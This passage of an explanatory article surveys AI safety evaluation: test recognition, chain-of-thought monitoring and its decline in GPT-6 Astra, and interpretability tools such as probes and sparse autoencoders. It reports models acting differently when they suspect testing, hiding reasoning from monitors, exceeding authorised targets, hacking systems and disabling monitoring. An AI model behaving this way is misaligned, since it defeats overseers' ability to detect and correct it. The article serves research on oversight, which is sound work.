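| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Both models scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might have carried out the attack.

Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did far better than Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues do not know why, because these models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers mentioned alignment.

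A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the test understate the danger. If it instead suspects that the people and systems in the task are simulated, it may behave worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. This second possibility makes GPT-6 Astra's result hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

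In Anthropic's own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident it had investigated, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models had scored 1 and 0.3 per cent in AISI's exercises. Anthropic's version had no solution within the permitted scope, which may account for much of the difference. The rate from one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

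Anthropic tentatively attributes the improvement to training. It could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, but this reasoning had become less common across its released models. It found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. This result is better evidence than a comparison between released models, which differ in many ways. But the separate evaluation was also a test, so the trained model may have recognised it too.

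The formula for misbehaviour in tests gives a rough estimate of how often Opus 5 would have to recognise a test for recognition alone to explain its improvement. Suppose that Opus 5 misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, so that u is 60 per cent, and never misbehaves when it suspects a test of alignment. It would then have to recognise about 98 per cent of AISI's exercises to bring its rate down to 1 per cent. In Anthropic's version, where the rate fell from 80 to 30 per cent, it would have to recognise about 63 per cent. The model could be recognising nearly every exercise, particularly if it often doesn't mention it, but that is a strong assumption. Part of the improvement is therefore probably real, although neither organisation has shown how much.

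### Separating good conduct from test recognition

In December 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Besides running fixed tests, the company monitors its models during training and internal use and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site The Decoder.

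More monitoring can reveal bad behaviour, but researchers need an experiment to find out why a model behaves well. They would keep the task the same and change only whether the model believes it is being tested, much as mouse researchers changed only the temperature. If the model behaves equally well when it has strong reasons to think the situation is real, recognising a test cannot explain its good behaviour. However, a prompt that insists the situation is real may look like part of a test, and neither the model's remarks nor existing probes can reliably confirm that its belief has changed.

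An easier check is to compare a model's behaviour on questions that look more and less like a test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this while measuring how additional training on harmful advice changes a model's behaviour. Behaviour changed at least as much on the questions that looked most like a test as on the others, so recognising a test did not seem to have distorted the result. But all the questions were recognisably test-like, so Kaplan could not rule out that distortion.

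Bad conduct is easier to interpret than good conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model states that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 made the same statement about real people, so the statement is a poor reason to discount bad conduct.

The best independent method is probably to build tests from real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. Because the prompts come from actual users, they contain few of the cues that reveal a staged test. OpenAI has also extended the method to agents that use tools, where the simulated tool results must be realistic too. However, the earlier model's messages remain in the conversation. Li and colleagues'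 experiment with rewritten endings shows that these messages leave a detectable trace, so a new model might notice that it did not write them.

Replaying conversations also can't show what happens after the new model's reply, since the real user never saw it. To find out, developers have to compare test results with how the model behaves after release, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Outside evaluators can rarely do either, because companies usually can't share users' private conversations. Some researchers use public collections instead, but Donnelly and colleagues caution that WildChat, one of the most popular, may contain an unusual amount of toxic material and many prompts that resemble tests.

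## Reading a model's written reasoning

A model that behaves well in a test may have recognised the test, so developers also want to know why it behaved as it did. The most direct way is to read its chain of thought. Developers usually have another AI model, called a monitor, read this text and flag anything suspicious. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said its monitoring of reasoning text would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

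Monitoring of this kind assumes that reasoning that matters for safety appears in the text. The candidate hidden variable is reasoning that a model does without writing it down, in the numbers it computes between one word and the next. All models do some of this, such as when they recognise a test without mentioning it. Until recently, there was a good argument that they could not do very much unwritten reasoning.

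### Why hard problems should need writing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the layer below. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains how this limits the reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Results move only upwards through the stack. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but a result from the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it.

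If a model has L layers and writes n tokens before it answers, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before is therefore roughly

longest chain ≈ L × (n + 1)

A model with 100 layers can do about 100 sequential steps of computation if it answers immediately, and about 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens first. People hit a similar limit when they do long multiplication in their heads, so they use paper.

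Korbak and colleagues concluded that models must use their written reasoning as working memory on hard enough tasks. They also expected people to be able to understand it, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary senses. The most serious harms, such as sabotaging a company without anyone noticing, seem to require a lot of planning, so some of that planning should appear in the written reasoning.

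The argument has gaps, most of which Korbak and colleagues pointed out. A model may write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part silently. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. When a model could do a task silently, it writes out its reasoning only because it tends to, and further training might change that tendency. The argument also doesn't establish how hard a task has to be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. That depends on how much the model can do in one pass through its layers, and developers keep building models that can do more.

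### Five conditions for useful monitoring

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The first is that the text exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in numbers instead of language, but no leading developer has confirmed using such a design. A less drastic change is a looped model, which runs its results through the same layers several times before writing a token. With k loops, the longest chain of steps per token grows from L to k × L. According to media reports, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a looped design, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

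People must also be able to read the text. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model words its reasoning, so the wording can drift into a private shorthand. Davies and Bearman propose that developers rate readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using a model grader whose scores they have compared with human ratings.

Readable text can still mislead unless it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model might settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. It might need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words are little more than filler. Or it might encode information in its choice of words that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice. No single test detects all of these. Researchers look for filler by altering the text and checking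 whether the answer changes. They look for concealed information by rewording the text without changing its meaning and checking whether the model does worse.

The monitor then has to detect the harmful behaviour that a faithful text describes. A weak monitor may miss it, and biased arguments like those Mythos 5 wrote about its targets may mislead even a strong one. Finally, reading the text has to reveal more than watching the model's actions does. If a monitor that sees only the commands a model runs catches just as much, developers have little reason to preserve the text.

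Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and found that none of them reported on all five conditions, though each condition was covered by at least one of them. Outsiders often cannot see the raw reasoning text, which makes the reports hard to check. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning but not that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons.

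### Planting a hint

The best-known test of faithfulness looks for justifications that leave out the real reason for an answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers corrected for answers that changed by chance. In three-quarters of these cases, a monitor that relied on Claude's text would have seen no sign of the hint's influence.

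This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit an important influence, but weaker evidence about serious misbehaviour. A model can use a hint in a single pass through its layers, so it doesn't need to write about it. The test therefore measures whether models tend to write down what influences them on simple questions. It doesn't show whether a model could plan something complicated without writing.

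OpenAI included tests with planted influences in a broader set of 13 evaluations, which it described in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). A monitor reads the text and judges, for instance, whether a hint affected the answer or whether the model cheated on a programming task. The score multiplies two rates:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

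A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

The results, from December 2025, were mostly reassuring. In almost every setting, monitors that read the written reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Reinforcement learning had not noticeably reduced monitorability in the two large training runs OpenAI examined, though the company cautioned that much larger runs might do so. One exception was a test of whether models changed their judgements to please the user, where the reasoning revealed very little.

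OpenAI also trained a family of models whose amounts of initial training differed by a factor of about 100. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that a smaller model that wrote more could nearly match a larger model that wrote less, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computing power to do this, which OpenAI called a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

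### When training scored the reasoning by accident

The paper by Korbak and colleagues had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, among others. It called monitorability a "fragile" opportunity and described several ways of losing it. More reinforcement learning could make the text less readable, and new designs could let models reason without words. Developers could also undermine monitorability by scoring the reasoning text during training. If a model gets a lower score whenever it writes that it intends to cheat, it may learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

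OpenAI later discovered that it had done this by accident. It had built a system to detect such mistakes and used it to search earlier training runs. In some of them, the model graders that helped set the rewards could see the reasoning text. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and exposed the text in 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes.

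OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little harm. Graders that could see the text gave about the same scores as graders that could not, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got the same monitorability score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Before publishing, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which responded with Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought its evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. But the evidence could rule out only a large effect. Suppose that a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and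 the grader marked it down only then. The share of all training attempts in which this happened would be

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as large, apparently through a slip.) Comparing average scores would not reveal so rare a difference. Yet leading companies do so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny share of it might teach the model to leave out such remarks. The monitorability score would not change, because the text would be as informative as before about everything else.

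The reviewer put the chance that the mistake had suppressed signs of dangerous goals in this way at perhaps 3 per cent. If it had, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, but researchers would have lost evidence about the model's goals. When OpenAI deliberately scored the text in experiments, it found no substantial changes in the properties it measured, but it did not measure how often a model mentions bad intentions, which might change at a different rate.

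Redwood Research also warned against focusing on this one mistake. Developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning. Training a model to give acceptable final answers can also affect how it writes its reasoning, even if no grader sees that text.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model's release on 3 September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI tested three kinds of monitor: one that saw only the reasoning text, one that saw only actions and outputs, and one that saw both. The text-only monitor and the monitor that saw both did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most text lengths. The monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra.

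Most of the decline occurred because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, which left the monitor with less evidence. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in several tests it largely closed for longer texts.

In two tests with planted influences, the gap remained even when Astra wrote at length. The influence changed Astra's answers, but the reason it wrote down appeared unrelated to the influence. Hint tests are designed to detect this kind of unfaithfulness. In one of the two tests, which concerned a patient's opinion on a health question, Astra's final answers cited the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Some of the evidence was therefore in the answers, where a monitor reading only the reasoning would have missed it.

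OpenAI also tested Astra with its written reasoning switched off. Without it, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models could, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer and so left no room to reason elsewhere in the output. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers, but the result shows that Astra can do many tasks without the written reasoning that earlier models needed for them.

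According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but still considered the model's reasoning readable and informative.

### Why better models need less writing

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The study examines how several stages of development affect what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can follow instructions about the form and content of its reasoning text. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can improve a model's ability to follow such instructions, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence.

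Silent reasoning improved with some changes to the model's design and with lower perplexity after the initial training on text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing blindly among ten equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

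Reducing perplexity is the purpose of initial training, so developers can't avoid this cause the way they can avoid showing reasoning text to a grader. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their text as they become more intelligent. They are right to call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, because a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down.

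### Problems solved without written working

AISI has measured silent reasoning by giving models mathematics problems to answer without written working. It measures difficulty by how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December 2026 findings. For the earlier models AISI had tested, the figure was only about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, but a nearly sevenfold increase is too large to be explained by their imprecision.

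An independent estimate supports this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks, including puzzles and problems that require looking up one fact after another. It estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes, although anything from 8 minutes to an hour was possible because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

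Solving a 40-minute mathematics problem differs from planning a crime for 40 minutes, because the problem comes with everything needed to solve it, whereas an agent trying to sabotage a company has to discover how its systems work and react to what it finds. Much of that would show in its actions. A model may also be unusually good at competition mathematics because it has practised so much of it. The measurements therefore show that the amount of reasoning models can do silently has risen steeply, but they do not show which kinds of harm a model could now plan without writing.

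### What the text still adds

Reading a model's reasoning still helps. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, monitors that could see the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, as they had with earlier models. The advantage shrank because the reasoning became less informative and the actions became more informative, though some of the apparent improvement in reading actions came from monitors misjudging GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning.

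A model's written reasoning is most valuable when its actions are ambiguous. Many severely harmful actions, such as deleting a company's data, are incriminating enough by themselves. But if a model does a poor job of safety research, its work may look the same whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose, and its reasoning may be the only evidence of which it was. Tomek Korbak, joint first author of the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, wrote after Astra's release that monitoring written reasoning had "no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

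Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several other safety measures. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 of its own past coding tasks in simulation, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. It reported that Astra did so in none of the cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 per cent.

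A less monitorable model could get fewer flags because the monitor missed more. That probably doesn't explain most of the difference between Astra and its predecessor. The serious category consists largely of visible actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, and Astra's actions were easier to judge. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference in flags remained when OpenAI left those tasks out. The perfect score on staying within the target is harder to rely on, because in simulated security exercises that AISI ran for the system card, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

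### A risk that the field named in advance

Silent reasoning is not a field-wide blind spot in the way the two kinds of Cepheid were. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more in their internal activity, and they asked developers to measure this and publish the results. OpenAI built tests within months and released many of them for others to use in April 2026, as *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. In May, AISI warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode, in a report based on interviews with 25 experts. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces that report. When the decline came, OpenAI's tests detected it, and the company disclosed it on the day it released the model.

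The field misjudged how quickly models would become harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report on AISI's testing, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Forecasters expected years of gradual progress, but progress overtook their forecasts within months. Reassuring results also went out of date quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported as good news that models had little control over their reasoning text, but by September Astra had much more.

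Knowing about the risk also did not prevent the decline. Korbak and colleagues had suggested that developers might return to an earlier version of a model if it became less monitorable during training. OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better aligned than its predecessor, and added monitoring of how Astra uses tools for outside customers. Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI has said it will not accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the commitment does not specify the limit.

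Researchers could still have a smaller blind spot within the known problem. Switching off written reasoning shows how much a model can do without it, but not what the model is computing, much as a microscope showed how many cells a culture plate had missed but not their species. The monitorability tests cover only the kinds of behaviour that researchers thought to include. If training taught a model to omit one rare kind of remark, as in Redwood Research's example, its scores could stay the same, and reading more of its text would not reveal the omission.

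## Interpreting a model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may still show information that its written reasoning leaves out. For each token a language model processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers (2,304 in the small open model Gemma 2 2B). A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it rises and falls with many unrelated subjects. Most researchers therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of proportions across the whole list. The more strongly the text involves the concept, the further the activity extends in that direction.

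If models store each concept as a single direction, a tool that finds those directions has found the concepts the model uses. The candidate hidden variable is whatever the model stores in some other way. Researchers have good evidence that models store many concepts as directions, but not that they store all of them this way. In 2024, for example, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires two directions that mean little separately.

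### Training a probe

A probe tests for one concept at a time. To build one for harmful requests, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, run the model on all of them, and record the activity x at one layer. They then choose a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes out close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others. Here w·x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the results, and p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The weights form a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity extends along it.

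Probes take almost no extra compute to run, because the model already computes the activity they read. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published designs that month for probes that can screen requests in live products. But researchers can build a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. A successful probe shows that information about the concept is present in the activity, but not that the model uses it.

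### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. Researchers train it to rebuild the activity x by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time. It first computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned constants, and f replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of z are called latents, and most of them are zero for any given token. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x. For Gemma 2 2B, one common choice is 73,728 latents, or 32 for each number. The reason is a theory called superposition, which holds that a network can store more concepts than it has numbers by letting their directions overlap, as long as only a few are active at once.

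The autoencoder then adds up the directions:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

where x̂ is the reconstruction, m is the number of latents, d₁ is the direction that belongs to the first latent, and b_dec is another list of constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. In the sparsity term, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' sizes, and λ sets how much that sum counts toward the total. Suppose switching on one more latent at a strength of 0.5 would reduce the error by 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the latent adds 0.05 to the sparsity term, so switching it on lowers the total. If λ is 1, it adds 0.5, so it stays off. Some versions have no λ and instead limit how many latents can be active.

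Neither term measures meaning, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent stands for. Because there are too many latents to inspect by hand, a language model reads the passages in which a latent is most active and writes an explanation, such as "words about economic development". A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in other text. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

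### Interpretable latents in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this score on networks that had learned nothing about language. They took models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained autoencoders on the result. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the latents scored about as well as those from the trained network. The scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that gave the network a new random list of numbers for a word each time it appeared.

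This may be because each word always entered the random networks used as the control as the same list of numbers, so the later activity still carried some information about which word it was. One latent was active on the word "papers", and its explanation sensibly mentioned academic papers and court documents. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one word or a handful. In the later layers of trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of words, and some of these also had accurate explanations.

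A high average score is therefore not evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues note that the test does not show that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. A random network is also an imperfect control, because it preserves some of the structure of the text. In earlier work on one-layer models, the score did separate trained from random networks.

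The score has other weaknesses. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the scoring procedure. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports structural shortcuts in the data that researchers use to evaluate explanations.

### Known directions that autoencoders missed

With a real model, nobody knows the right list of concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got round this by making artificial activity from 3,200 directions they had chosen themselves, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder on it and measured the explained variance:

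explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activity. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

When some directions were active far more often than others, as in real models, all four types scored about 0.71. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, TopK found nearly all of them, while another type found 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about two-thirds of the variance. The poor results occurred even though the artificial activity fitted the assumption about directions perfectly.

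The autoencoders found almost only the most common directions. The rarest were active about once in 300,000 samples, so leaving them out barely changed the average error. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since a model's most dangerous plans would presumably be rare too.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activity while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well at detecting and editing concepts. But the constraint was sometimes mild. In one version, each direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). This version could still learn a good deal, because a direction that moved that far could have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction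 unrelated to its starting one.

### Several explanations for the same activity

Méloux and colleagues make a broader argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the salmon in the brain scanner. They collect reports that most kinds of interpretability method have produced convincing explanations of random networks. They also gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, and a simple probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Presumably the network preserved enough information about the words for the probe to learn the difference itself.

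One recommendation is to run every method on a randomised copy of the network as well, to see what the trained network adds. Neuroscientists cannot randomise a brain, but AI researchers can easily make this comparison. When Méloux and colleagues tried it with probes, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker.

They think a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. Large networks often contain more than one pathway that can produce a given behaviour. If researchers switch off one pathway and the behaviour continues, they may conclude that the pathway did nothing, when another has taken over. Comparing the trained network with a random one doesn't help researchers choose between the explanations, because they are all about the trained network.

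How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who can use it to predict and change the model's behaviour may not care that a different explanation would have worked too. Méloux and colleagues favour judging explanations by such uses. But a developer who wants to show that a model has no hidden goal must rule out the other explanations.

### Autoencoders against simple probes

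Google DeepMind's interpretability team reasoned that if autoencoders find a model's real concepts, they should help with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had tried to detect harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with different jailbreaks. They expected a detector built from a few clear concepts to generalize better to the new prompts.

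The autoencoder latents did worse than an ordinary probe, which had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent fell short of this, and a combination of about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team cut back its basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion from many data sets. Autoencoders occasionally beat the standard methods, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain.

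Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than a probe in this comparison, because a probe learns from labelled examples of exactly what it has to detect. A rule based on a few concepts also won't necessarily work better on new prompts just because the concepts are real. His objection is a good reason not to treat the comparison as a test of whether autoencoders find real concepts.

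But the objection doesn't explain another result. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of x, so it could use everything the autoencoder had kept. The probe's performance dropped by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent, and tests on familiar prompts alone would barely have shown this.

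*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines this discarded part, x − x̂. A linear function of x predicted about half of it and more than 90 per cent of its size. The remainder may be different in kind from the predictable part. Larger autoencoders mostly did badly on the same passages as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not be enough to capture the rest. Researchers can at least measure how much activity an autoencoder leaves unexplained, whereas chemists could not measure the lead in their own water. But the amount is a poor guide to its importance, because the unexplained part may be what a safety check needs.

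### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that autoencoders are often weak tools for working with concepts researchers already know, but argue that they are much better at revealing unknown ones. This defence is strong in principle because nobody can train a probe for a variable they have not thought of.

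In the DeepMind project, one autoencoder latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have used the same shortcut without anyone noticing. The team removed this and similar differences between the sets before comparing the two methods, so the autoencoder had helped improve the probe that outperformed it. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws.

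A planted flaw tests discovery better because the researchers know the right answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using autoencoders among other methods. But Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well, which makes the result weaker evidence for autoencoders in particular.

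### Describing the activity in English

A newer method replaces the dictionary of directions with ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two models together. The verbalizer turns the activity x into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover x from the text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor succeeds. In the versions evaluated, the reconstructions explained between 60% and 80% of the variance in x. Because a text can describe a plan or a relationship, the method does not require each concept to have its own direction, but it does assume that English can express whatever matters.

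The researchers checked some of the descriptions in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Because the data existed independently of the descriptions, finding it was good evidence that they were right.

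In another experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but according to the instructions, even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took a description of the model's activity, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity as it ran. This produced odd answers much more often than a random change to the activity did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it had probably changed how the model represented the reward. Such interventions are not always reliable; an attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

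The descriptions also helped AI agents find the cause of a planted flaw more often than other tools did. The agents could succeed even without the training data, when the data search that did so well in the earlier audit would be impossible.

### False details in the descriptions

The verbalizer also produces false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, and a safety assessment needs claims about what the model was thinking.

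The descriptions also agreed strongly with the latents of sparse autoencoders. This is weaker support than it seems, because both methods learn by reconstructing the same activity and could miss the same things.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can identify a state without explaining it, much as a postcode identifies a street without describing it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that a description can pass the reconstruction test without capturing what the model is sensitive to, and reports that this happens in practice.

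Longer training does not reliably solve the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that longer training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported detail. In Anthropic's experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The two studies used different models and measures, so they may both be right. Chen reduced the growth in unsupported detail by training the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activity that would fit a text, instead of a single point.

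In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests closer to an auditor's work, such as detecting that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell. A developer who judged the method only by its reconstructions could therefore train it past the point where it was most useful.

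Anthropic has also developed a method called the Jacobian lens. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, results from it suggest that models do multi-step reasoning with a small set of concepts they could put into words, and that other processing is more automatic. If so, describing a model's activity in English may work better for deliberate planning than for automatic habits.

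### Use in safety assessments

Developers continue to use these tools despite the negative results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes. Anthropic used autoencoder latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work.

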